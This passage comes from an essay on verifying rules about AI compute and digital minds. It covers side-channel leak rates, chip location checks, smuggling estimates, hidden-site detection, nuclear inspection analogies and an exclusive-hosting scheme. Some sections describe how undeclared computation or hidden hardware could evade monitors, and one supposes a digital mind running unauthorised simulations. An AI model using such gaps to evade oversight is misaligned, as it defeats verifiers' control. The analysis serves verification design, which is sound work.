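A ban on simulating suffering can't rest on checking outputs, because the violation is complete as soon as the simulation runs. The argument from motive is also weaker here. Someone might run the simulation to learn a single fact, which could be exported in a few bits. Or they may not need to export anything. An AI company's customers are outside the data centre, but a digital mind lives inside it and could simulate other people just to satisfy its own curiosity.

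A limit on thinking speed is an intermediate case. Suppose a mind secretly thinks ten times as long as it declares before answering a question. If the extra thought changes the answer, recomputing the declared thought will give a different answer and expose the violation. If the answer stays the same, the outputs contain no evidence of the extra thought.

Cankaya and colleagues regard undeclared computation combined with a very short message as the main remaining risk. They recommend additional checks on how busy the chips are, such as taps on the network inside the data centre. A verifier could also use the power meters and memory tests already described, and would have to rely mainly on all these checks to enforce rules about what happens inside the data centre.

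### Guards, cables and missing parts

The scheme depends on physical security. Cankaya assumes that guards or cameras constantly monitor the outer perimeter, the cabling of the taps, and everyone who enters, including which devices they touch. Sensors scan for suspicious radio signals and sounds. Inspectors examine random samples of the optical parts and seals, and check who made each device. Neither side trusts a processor that the other side made, even after inspection. The prover may also want inspectors with different backgrounds who watch each other.

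MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* surveys ways to stop information from bypassing the taps. It finds that sealing a data centre becomes much cheaper if the verifier can tolerate a leak of a few thousand bits a second. At 5,000 bits a second, a terabyte would take about 50 years to leak out, but the one-gigabyte model in the table would take less than 19 days. Cankaya and colleagues think trying to stop every bit is probably futile.

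Nobody has tested the complete gateway in hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical data-centre connection carries 100 billion. Other researchers have reached that speed with an active warden built on a reprogrammed commercial switch, but a treaty would probably need a device with fixed circuits. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

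It is also unclear how much of a data centre's traffic can be explained by recomputation, since much of it is logins, file transfers and messages that coordinate the machines. Cankaya lists other open problems, such as how to power the evaluation room securely and how to raise an alarm when the two sides' devices disagree.

David (in Somerville) thinks that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that verification tools would allow them to restart. A digital mind that runs in one of those data centres would not run at all until the data centre restarted.

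### Checking inference but not learning

Most of these methods are much closer to working for inference than for training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes inference-only verification from training verification. The first would show that monitored hardware does nothing except run permitted models, which could support a pause on all training. The second would check that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of operations. Training verification is arguably harder, but it could allow some training to continue.

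Lui thinks inference-only verification is useful but warns against putting all or most technical and political effort into it. Training is difficult to monitor partly because of the amount of data involved. Cankaya says monitoring it requires either a sealed perimeter as large as the whole training cluster or taps on the internal network, which carries far more traffic than the connection to the outside.

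This choice matters a great deal for a digital mind that keeps learning. Under an inference-only rule, the mind would have to stop changing its weights and rely on notes or whatever fits in its working memory. If the rule made an exception for its learning, the verifier could no longer be sure she was checking the mind she had approved.

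## Hardware that nobody declared: tracking chips and finding hidden sites

The verifier can seal, meter or test a machine only if she knows where it is. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification scheme is only about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest part, because a prover who wants to cheat will do it where detection is least likely. Precise proofs at known sites therefore provide little assurance if the prover can easily run a mind at an unknown one.

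The verifier can follow every chip from the factory so that none goes missing, or she can search for places where missing chips might be running. The United States has faced this problem on a large scale since 2022, when it restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and had to find out where the chips went.

### Bounding a chip's distance by its reply time

In October 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published a report on whether tracking chips would help to enforce these controls. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, one of the report's three authors. The report compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and several kinds of geolocation. A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based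 location verification met all four criteria.

Trusted servers can ping a chip to apply distance bounding, the timing check described earlier, on the scale of countries. Suppose a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 4 milliseconds. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the signal can't have travelled more than 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres and can't be in mainland China. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third more slowly, which reduces the distance to about 400 kilometres. Each reply time places the chip within a circle around that server, so with several servers, the chip must be where the circles overlap.

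The verifier learns much less from a slow reply. If the reply takes 60 milliseconds, the chip could be in Beijing, or close to the verifier on a congested network.

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of pings and physical inspections, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar. CSET still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up a suspicious result. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years.

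Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET figure reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). A circle with that radius has about twice the area of Greater London. This is good enough to show that a chip is still in Malaysia, but not to distinguish a declared data centre from another building across town. It also doesn't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

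The chip signs its replies, so the check also depends on a secret key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel instead propose recognising each GPU by small physical quirks in its hardware. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out GPUs to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far. According to Voltgrid News, the signed reports it relies on work only on Nvidia's two latest generations, which excludes the older H100.

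A server can ping only the chips it knows about, so the verifier needs a registry that lists every chip and its owner. It can then investigate any chip that stops answering. IAPS also thinks that location checks would work better with a central registry. Some chips will stop answering only because they have broken. If 1 percent of a million registered chips fail each year, someone has to inspect 10,000 broken chips annually. Baker and colleagues therefore want to track chips until they are destroyed, though they suggest checking random samples and perhaps exempting people who own only a few.

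### How many chips went missing

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers had in early 2026. She doesn't name the source. The most likely source is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a median of 466,000 chips and a 90 percent chance that the true number is between 211,000 and 1.09 million. ChinaTalk's earlier estimate of 452,000 also fits, but it counts H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100 chip. In that unit, Epoch AI's median is about 660,000, because many of the smuggled chips were newer and faster than the H100.

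Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated this figure in two ways. The first starts with indictments and news reports from the two years, which describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI reduced this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. This gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second method multiplies the number of sellers on China's black market by the number of chips each one sells, which gives a median of 700,000.

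These results are reassuringly close, but both depend on guesses. For the first route, Epoch AI assumed that about 25 percent of smuggling is detected, a figure based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. It thinks the true rate could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent, and a 10 percent rate would imply eight times as much smuggling as an 80 percent rate. The market data are also thin. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The advertised stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, a figure that CNAS calls patchy and probably unreliable.

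Feldgoise points out that the known cases add up only to a minimum. The same is true of proofs of computation. Finding the total requires knowing how much remains hidden.

One case in Epoch AI's data shows how a registry could help track chips. A cloud company in Singapore had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. These figures leave about 50,000 chips unaccounted for but don't show where they are, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

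### Looking for a whole site

A cluster of several thousand chips needs a building, a large power supply, cooling and staff, and the verifier can look for each of these.

She can use production records to estimate how many chips to expect. If the factories made more chips than the registry lists, the difference is roughly how much hardware she is looking for. Data centres also contain many other specialised parts, so she can ask the suppliers of these parts who bought them.

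Satellite images, including infrared ones, can show construction and waste heat. Ten thousand accelerators give off about 10 MW of heat, equal to the electricity use of 8,000 average American homes. Baker and colleagues nevertheless treat satellite images only as a supplement, because a determined state could hide a site from them. They note that unusual construction could itself expose the site, because it requires specialised contractors, whose employees might talk or attract an intelligence agency's attention.

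Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, that one state can see the broad shape of another's investments in chips and power without its cooperation, but can't reliably learn what the machines compute. Once inspectors suspect a site, they have to visit it. At declared sites, they can check for hidden rooms by comparing the building with its plans during construction, as nuclear inspectors do.

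People may be the best source of information about a hidden site. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that AI companies listed for their models and found 287 for GPT-4, not including Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 287 people, the chance of at least one report is

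1 − 0.99²⁸⁷ ≈ 94 percent.

With three people, it is 3 percent. In practice, people influence one another, and a state would choose loyal staff and watch them. Baker and colleagues also expect that AI will reduce the number of people such projects need, and AI already writes most of the code at leading laboratories.

It is uncertain how large a site could stay hidden, and proposals differ on how small a site the verifier should look for. Baker and colleagues are concerned with the equivalent of thousands of high-end chips. Harack and colleagues conservatively assume that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, so their scheme also has to include small data centres. A draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 would require states to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A cluster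 of 16 H100s is about the size of two ordinary servers and is far too small to find from a satellite.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq how much a system of declarations can miss. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected it. In the 1980s the inspectors checked the nuclear material that Iraq declared, mostly at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and found no diversion.

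After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider access. With help from defectors and national intelligence agencies, they uncovered a large secret Iraqi programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that routine inspections didn't cover. The earlier inspectors had accounted correctly for the declared material, but this could not have revealed material that Iraq never declared.

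The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that each state can choose to sign. A state that signs has to report on its nuclear material and much else, including uranium mines, research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can ask to see any place on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there. They can also take samples from the surroundings.

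An AI agreement could copy much of this. States would declare their data centres, chip factories and purchases of chip-making machines, and inspectors could visit suspicious buildings at short notice. But there is no good equivalent of the samples. A cloth wiped along a wall can pick up particles of enriched uranium years after the work has stopped. A computer gives off only heat, which soon disperses, and any record in its memory can be erased.

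Even with its wider powers, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies, Baker and colleagues note. In 2009, for example, the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, after their intelligence services had found it.

### When one missing chip matters

The IAEA bases its detection goals on a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms, roughly what a state would need to make one bomb. Inspectors try to detect the loss of that much and can tolerate smaller discrepancies.

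For a treaty on training frontier models, the corresponding quantity is thousands of chips. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. One H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed would take about 8,000 years to reach that total, so such a treaty can ignore single chips. But the same chip could run one digital mind in real time, if a mind needs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. For a rule that covers everything a mind computes, the significant quantity is therefore one chip, and an hour of use may be enough for a violation.

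Neither kind of rule would work with smuggling at today's level. Epoch AI compares 660,000 H100-equivalents to the entire stock that xAI, a leading AI company, had at the end of 2025. The difference between the two kinds of rule appears when enforcement improves.

| H100-equivalents missing | Minds that need 1,000 each | Minds that need one each | Minds that need 0.01 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 660,000 (Epoch AI's median) | 660 | 660,000 | 66 million |
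| 6,600 (99 percent less) | 6 | 6,600 | 660,000 |
| 660 (99.9 percent less) | 0 | 660 | 66,000 |

The smallest requirement in the table is the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the human brain, and the largest is roughly what a detailed emulation would need just to fit in memory. The column for 1,000 chips also shows how many clusters of that size somebody could assemble. If enforcement eliminated 99.9 percent of smuggling, the remaining chips would pose little threat to a treaty on training, but they could still run hundreds of undeclared minds or more, unless each mind is very large.

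Feldgoise says that preventing smuggling completely would be impossible, and that enforcement aims to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings. That aim makes sense for export controls. In Epoch AI's list of diversion cases, two alleged schemes account for more than 80 percent of the chips. The smallest case is a college student with six A100s, which together have the computing power of about two H100s. Such cases barely affect the total, but for a rule about digital minds, the student's chips are two possible hosts for a mind.

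Sampling also works much less well on this scale. If 1,000 chips are missing from a registry of a million, a random check of 3,000 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. To have the same chance of finding a single missing chip, the verifier would have to check 950,000.

The other signs of a hidden site also become harder to detect as the site gets smaller. One accelerator fits in a cupboard, uses about as much electricity as one American home and needs only one person to run it. A neighbour or relative might still report it, but satellite images and electricity records would show nothing unusual.

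Baker and colleagues left out computing on this scale. To cover it, a verifier would need more precise methods and might have to inspect people's own computers. They see the omission partly as an advantage, because it limits governments' reach. If a rule about digital minds made the same compromise, some minds would run undetected.

### Controlling production

Chip making is easier to watch than chip use because it takes place in very few factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of Nvidia's most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns. If inspectors gave each chip an identity before it left the factory, the registry could start out complete.

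Even there, the count would have to be very precise. Suppose a factory makes a million good chips a year and scraps 250,000 defective ones. If the scrap count is off by 1 percent, 2,500 chips could be missing. Inspectors would have to watch every reject being destroyed and compare the total with separate counts of the memory chips and packaging that each accelerator needs. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, companies used to send employees to watch a production run and follow the crates to their destination. This was expensive and open to abuse, and it is hard to do for millions of chips.

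Chips could also be designed to stop working without a current licence, so a missing chip would be useless even if nobody found it. Baker and colleagues point out that the verifier would first have to find all the chip factories, and perhaps the older clusters whose chips have no such lock.

Chip production is already spreading. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B AI chips in 2024, when about a million Nvidia GPUs reached China legally, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, forecast that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC's capacity would soon stop limiting the production of Ascend chips. SMIC doesn't have ASML's most advanced machines, so controlling only those machines would not be enough. Every country with its own chip factories would have to admit inspectors, and one that refused could supply everyone else.

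Older hardware may be the harder problem. Iraq's secret programme relied partly on electromagnetic separation, a 1940s method that other countries had long since abandoned as inefficient. Someone who wants to run one mind in secret may not care about efficiency. Three A100s, from 2020, are about as fast as one H100. At Carlsmith's lowest figure, 10¹³ operations a second, a PlayStation 5 would be fast enough, and Sony has sold more than 80 million of them. Its 16 gigabytes of memory may well be too little for a human-like mind, but nobody knows how much such a mind needs. Controls on new chips would not affect any of these machines until they wore out and had to be replaced.

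Verification also gets harder over time, as chips improve and software needs fewer operations for the same task. Baker and colleagues think it is probably impossible to prevent violations of a fixed computing limit indefinitely. For frontier AI, they see verification as a way to gain time for society to prepare defences before dangerous capabilities spread. This approach doesn't work for a rule that protects minds, because better defences may keep the public safe from a dangerous model on somebody's home computer but do nothing for a person whose copy is running there.

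However, a rule about minds has one advantage, because an undeclared run of a particular mind requires a copy of that mind. Baker and colleagues mention that a developer might keep every copy of a model encrypted, so that only chips with suitable security features could decrypt it. If nobody had ever made an unprotected copy, the verifier could watch the places that hold the mind's data instead of every machine that could run it. This would not stop people from creating new minds on hidden hardware.

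## Nuclear warhead inspection: guarding the object while hiding its design

A verifier who guards the places that hold a mind's data must still confirm that the data are what the prover declared, even if she isn't allowed to read them. Similarly, nuclear inspectors want to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead, but the measurements that would confirm this also reveal the warhead's design, which nuclear states keep secret.

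Past treaties between the United States and Russia avoided the problem by counting warheads through the missiles and bombers that carry them. A treaty that covered warheads in storage, or required states to dismantle them, would need inspectors to examine the warheads themselves. The state that owns the warheads, called the host, would then be the prover, and the inspector would be the verifier.

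### Machines that show only pass or fail

Engineers first tried to solve this with information barriers, which are sealed machines that take the secret measurements, analyse them and show the inspector only a pass or a fail. Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* describes an early one, CIVET, which Brookhaven National Laboratory proposed in 1988 and American agencies tested on warheads during the 1990s. Sandia National Laboratories developed it into the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) between 1999 and 2001.

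TRIS compares each object with a template, a recording of the gamma rays from a reference warhead. The template is only 16 numbers, one for each range of gamma-ray energy (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020, *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*). In tests at Pantex, a plant in Texas that dismantles American warheads, TRIS reliably identified various types of weapons and components.

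Other machines check for agreed attributes, such as more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. They don't need a reference warhead, but specialists generally consider them easier to cheat because the host knows which thresholds an object has to meet.

Both kinds of machine contain electronics that the host and the inspector have to trust. The host worries that the machine will leak the host's secrets, and the inspector worries that it will approve any object. In Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), researcher Alexander Glaser points out that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the surroundings can produce a green light at will.

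*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that no inspection system had won wide acceptance after almost thirty years of research. The main difficulty was showing that a machine has no hidden switches or leaks. Kütt and Glaser's prototype uses the 6502, a 1970s processor that ran early home computers. It has only about 3,500 transistors, and its designers are very unlikely to have planned to sabotage warhead inspections. The designers of FlexHEG face the same difficulty with far more complex chips.

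### A reading that reveals nothing

Glaser, the computer scientist Boaz Barak and the physicist Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret measurement at all. They first presented it in 2012 and published it in *Nature* in 2014.

They explain the idea with marbles. Suppose the host has two cups of 37 marbles each and wants to show that the cups hold the same number without revealing it. The host secretly puts 63 marbles into each of two covered buckets. The inspector chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, and both buckets then hold 100. Since the two sides had agreed on 100 in advance, she learns only that the cups matched. If the cups held 37 and 40, both buckets could hold 100 only if the host had guessed her choice.

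For a warhead, inspectors count neutrons instead of marbles. The number that pass through depends on the warhead's shape and materials. The buckets are bubble detectors, which are tubes of gel containing tiny superheated droplets. When a fast neutron hits a droplet, the droplet expands into a lasting, visible bubble. The tubes contain no electronics. *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2013) describes an inspection that works roughly as follows.

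1. The inspector picks a reference warhead at random from those deployed on missiles. It goes into a sealed container, as do the warheads she wants to compare with it.

2. Both sides agree on a number of bubbles, Nmax, that a detector would collect with nothing in front of it. Suppose this is 1,000.

3. The inspector announces the angles and detector positions she wants to measure.

4. The host knows how many bubbles a real warhead should produce at each position. If the number is 300, it secretly preloads that detector with 700 by exposing it to neutrons.

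5. The host presents one set of preloaded detectors for each object. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind which object.

6. A neutron source irradiates the objects, and both sides count the bubbles. If the objects match, every detector shows about 1,000.

The counts are not exactly 1,000, because neutrons arrive at random. They follow a Poisson distribution, so an average of 1,000 has a typical deviation of √1,000, or about 32. The preload and the measurement both vary this way, and the sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count. The noise is therefore the same whether the preload averages 700 bubbles and the measurement 300, or the preload 400 and the measurement 600. The inspector could have produced statistically identical readings with a random number generator, without inspecting the warhead, which is what zero knowledge requires.

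If the host presents a substitute, its preloads have to match the objects the inspector assigns them to. With one reference and one substitute, the host has at best an even chance of this in each round, so five rounds would expose it with a probability of about 97 percent. More generally, if there are n objects and a mismatch escapes notice with probability β, the chance of passing one round with substitutes is at most

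1/n + β(1 − 1/n).

For ten objects and β = 0.1, this is 19 percent. Five independent rounds would reduce it to about one in 4,000.

### Lead rings and steel cubes

Glaser, Barak and Goldston simulated the inspection on an object made of concentric rings, which weapons laboratories use to calibrate imaging equipment. They replaced its tungsten rings with lead rings of the same size. They set the threshold so that 5 percent of genuine objects would fail and need retesting. With 60 to 65 detectors, the best statistical test missed the substitution less than 1 percent of the time.

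Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tried the method on real objects. They arranged 2-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a hood to represent the parts inside a warhead, and put a row of seven bubble detectors behind them. Each exposure took about four minutes, and ten exposures gave an expected total of 1,191 bubbles per detector.

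One of the five objects was identical to the reference. Each p-value below is the chance that a matching object would produce a reading at least as far from flat as the one observed.

| Object under the hood | P-value |
|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 0.474 |
| Pattern swapped from left to right | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added or removed | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ or less |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 0.013 |

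A test that rejects 5 percent of genuine objects would detect the last change, but one that rejects only 1 percent would miss it. Philippe and colleagues suggest a tighter criterion or repeated testing for changes this small. They used only one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so the experiment supports the principle but doesn't show how well the method would work on a warhead.

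*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reports another team's later test of a different physical method, in which neutrons pass through both the object and a filter whose composition only the host knows. The inspector can work out their combined mass, which gives her an upper limit on the object's mass but not its actual value.

### When an honest test goes wrong

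The flat reading protects the host only if the objects match and the equipment works. If the objects don't match, the reading reveals some of the secret pattern. This gives the host a reason not to cheat, but a mistake can also reveal the pattern.

A panel at Sandia reviewed the protocol in 2014, and *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) lists several such mistakes. A container slightly out of position would make the edges of parts visible. A small error repeated in every inspection could gradually reveal the design, even if each reading looked flat. If the neutron source failed to run, the detectors would show the host's preloads, from which the inspector could calculate the warhead's entire radiograph.

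One remedy is to mix up the detectors before counting, so that nobody knows which position each reading came from. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) also suggests photographing the detectors and leaving the film undeveloped, as a physical form of commitment. The host then checks the detectors in private and releases them only if they contain no secrets. The inspector compares them with the developed photographs to check that the host hasn't altered them.

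The panel also points out that repetition takes far longer in warhead inspection than in cryptography. A computer can finish a simple zero-knowledge exchange in seconds, but one warhead measurement could take tens of minutes or even hours. The panel doubts that inspectors could make many more than a few dozen measurements per warhead.

### What makes the reference real

The protocol shows that the objects match one another, but not that they are warheads. As the panel notes, a set of empty containers would also match perfectly. The inspector therefore needs at least one warhead, sometimes called the golden warhead, that she has reason to believe is real. The panel saw no way to avoid this requirement.

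A reference warhead taken from a deployed missile is more likely to be real, because a state that put fakes on its missiles would weaken its own deterrent. The panel suggests choosing several and comparing them. If a tenth of the warheads in a large missile field were fakes, the chance that three random picks were all fakes would be about one in a thousand, and a mixture of real and fake warheads would fail to match.

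The inspector must then make sure nobody swaps the reference on its way to the inspection. This requires a chain of custody, an unbroken record of where an object has been and who had access to it, supported by seals and surveillance. A newer version of TRIS carries tags made of reflective particles. Each tag has a unique pattern and shows whether anyone has opened the joint it covers.

Proofs about a digital mind need a reference too. A cryptographic commitment establishes a match more precisely than neutrons can, but a proof that a run used the committed weights doesn't show that those weights are the mind the rule covers. Somebody has to establish the weights' identity when the prover commits to them, using evidence from outside the proof.

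### Warheads that nobody presents

Even if the reference warhead is authentic, the protocol covers only the objects that the host presents. Glaser and Goldston call covert warheads outside the inspection system a separate and very important problem, but leave it aside. Solving it requires inventories and access to sites where undeclared warheads might be. The corresponding problem for a digital mind is computation that its compliance proofs don't cover.

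Cryptography can make an inventory easier to share. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport". Whenever a state moves, services or dismantles a warhead, its database issues a new commitment linked to the previous one. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the change obeyed the treaty, for example that the warhead didn't go to a forbidden location. The other state can occasionally ask to see selected entries. Each commitment combines an American and a Russian hash function, so it stays secure as long as either function does. The project's team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

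These proofs cover only what is in the database. A warhead that nobody entered has no passport, and the proofs about the others remain valid. Perry and Zhukov rely on the databases that both states already keep for their own use. They argue that these are probably accurate, because a state that loses track of a warhead risks theft or unauthorised use, and foreign intelligence might expose false records. Their argument about incentives is reasonable, but it isn't a proof, and it leaves considerable doubt about the totals. The US government estimates that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 non-strategic warheads.

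### Access that reassures also exposes

States rarely agree to let inspectors search everywhere for undeclared weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Access that shows whether a state is complying can also reveal weaknesses that an opponent could exploit.

In their model, a state that arms in secret succeeds in any one period with probability λ, and its success becomes public. If it hasn't succeeded, the other side detects the attempt with probability τ. The chance that cheating comes to light is therefore

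λ + τ(1 − λ).

If λ is 0.1, inspections that raise τ from 0.2 to 0.8 increase this chance from 28 to 82 percent. But the inspecting side may also learn so much that it would gain by breaking the agreement and attacking. An agreement is possible only if some level of access deters cheating without creating this temptation.

Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspections after the Gulf War for this reason. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them. But he lived in them, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons. A digital mind that refuses to let anyone read its memory could face the same suspicion, even if it only wants to keep its thoughts private.

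Better measurements can reduce the conflict. In talks on the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The final treaty allowed more limited inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Zero-knowledge methods also protect the details of objects that pass a known checkpoint. They help much less in a search for undeclared objects, because the inspector has to enter places the host would rather keep private.

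### Three inspections or seven

No practical amount of access removes all doubt, so the parties have to decide how much doubt to accept. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) draws this lesson for AI agreements from negotiations on a complete nuclear test ban. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides needed on-site inspections. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven.

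Suppose the instruments left 50 suspicious tremors a year, one of which was a secret test. Inspecting three tremors chosen at random would give a 6 percent chance of finding it, and inspecting seven would give a 14 percent chance. Seismologists can calculate such percentages, but they can't determine from seismology which is enough. Daley writes that both governments' numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The governments disagreed on other points too, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year didn't ban underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

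A rule about digital minds would also require deciding how much doubt to accept. The governments that made a similar decision in 1963 were protecting themselves. But if a government accepts a 6 percent gap in a rule against copying people without their consent, the harm falls on whoever is running in that gap, who probably had no part in the decision.

### Programs leave no material to count

A nuclear warhead contains kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which take large facilities to produce. Each new warhead uses up some of this material, so inspectors who know how much a state has made can put an upper limit on its warheads. The limit is rough, because for a state that has made 10 tonnes of plutonium, an error of 1 percent is 100 kilograms, or about twelve of the IAEA's significant quantities.

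Copying a program costs almost nothing and uses up no material, so an operator who erases a mind in front of an inspector may still have any number of copies, whereas a state that dismantles ten warheads has ten fewer. Perry and Zhukov's argument about incentives is also weaker for digital minds, because an operator can lose track of a copy without losing anything it needs.

Verifiers can count chips, much as inspectors counted missiles under past treaties. But a missile can carry only a few warheads, while a chip can run any number of different minds one after another.

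Chain of custody also works differently for a digital mind. A warhead sealed in a container can't be anywhere else, but a mind on a sealed server may also exist elsewhere, because somebody may have copied its data before the server was sealed. Custody would have to begin when the mind first existed and cover every machine that ever held its data.

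## A digital mind with a single permitted host: what zero knowledge still protects

One way to keep track of every copy of a digital mind's data is exclusive hosting, which allows the mind to run in only one place, on designated hardware under guard. The mind proves that its thinking obeys some rule without revealing anything else about that thinking.

Writers on digital minds have given reasons for wanting something like this. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) argues that society will need to govern what happens on any hardware that can house a mind, including privately owned computers, because otherwise someone could create, imprison, copy or murder a mind there unnoticed. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) imagines a society of brain emulations and expects most of them to fear mind-theft, because a thief could torture or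 enslave the stolen copy or learn its secrets.

*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes Anders Sandberg's proposal that emulations should have strict privacy and either own the hardware they run on or have legal protection for it. Sandberg adds that encrypted simulation or tamper-resistant hardware might help.

None of these authors proposes exclusive hosting as set out here or makes the collapse argument against it. Both are new and combine their ideas with the verification methods already described.

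### How the scheme would work

1. The mind's creator publishes a commitment to its data, and inspectors watch the erasure of every other copy.

2. The host installs the data on a machine in a guarded building. The data are unencrypted only inside an enclosure that detects tampering.

3. The mind runs. As it learns, the machine publishes new commitments, each linked to the last.

4. Every day the machine produces a zero-knowledge proof that the mind's run started from the committed state and obeyed the rule.

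5. Inspectors check that the declared work accounts for the capacity of all the host's machines.

6. The law forbids anyone else to run the mind, and the verifier looks for undeclared hardware elsewhere.

Suppose the mind is allowed to think at most ten times as fast as a human. Each day the verifier learns that the mind kept to the limit, but not what it thought about. The proofs show that the declared run complied, while the inspectors check the rest of the host's building for undeclared runs and the search covers the rest of the world.

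### The collapse argument

A sceptic could object that all this guarding makes the zero-knowledge proofs pointless.

1. Coverage requires facts about all the hardware that could run the mind.

2. Only a party with physical control of that hardware can establish those facts.

3. A party with physical control of hardware can read whatever runs on it.

4. Therefore, any party that can establish coverage can already read the mind, and a zero-knowledge proof hides nothing from it.

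Messages alone cannot show that a compliance proof covers all the computation a digital mind performs, so the verifier also needs facts about the machines that could run it. If every copy outside the permitted host has always been encrypted, the verifier needs facts only about the machines that could get the decryption key, which might be a few dozen instead of every computer in the world.

The second premise wrongly equates observing hardware with controlling it. An inspector who reads a meter or checks a seal learns something about a machine, but its owner still decides when it runs. Several parties can also each establish part of the facts, for instance if one watches the chip factories and another guards the host. Still, the premise becomes more plausible as the mind gets smaller. To rule out a hidden mind that fits on a single chip, inspectors might need the right to enter any home and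 examine any computer. That right is a large part of physical control, and Bostrom and Shulman's proposal to monitor private computers comes close to it.

The third premise is the weakest, because a host can have custody of a machine without having its keys, and several parties can share control of the machine. The premise does match a common rule of thumb in computer security. text/plain's *(The Futility of) Keeping Secrets from Yourself* (2023) warns that a design will fail if it relies on a program to keep a secret from an attacker on the same machine, because the attacker can undo the program's protections. This is good advice for password managers on ordinary computers, but it doesn't account for divided custody and control.

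The conclusion also goes too far, because a zero-knowledge proof hides information from a particular verifier, who need not be the host. If the host can read the mind and the verifier is a foreign government, the proof still keeps the mind's thoughts from that government. The government also doesn't have to trust the host about what the mind computed, though it must still trust the inspectors that nothing else ran.

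So even if all three premises were true, they would show only that zero knowledge can't protect a mind from whoever guards it. That would still be a serious limit, because the guard has the most power over the mind.

### Running a mind without being able to read it

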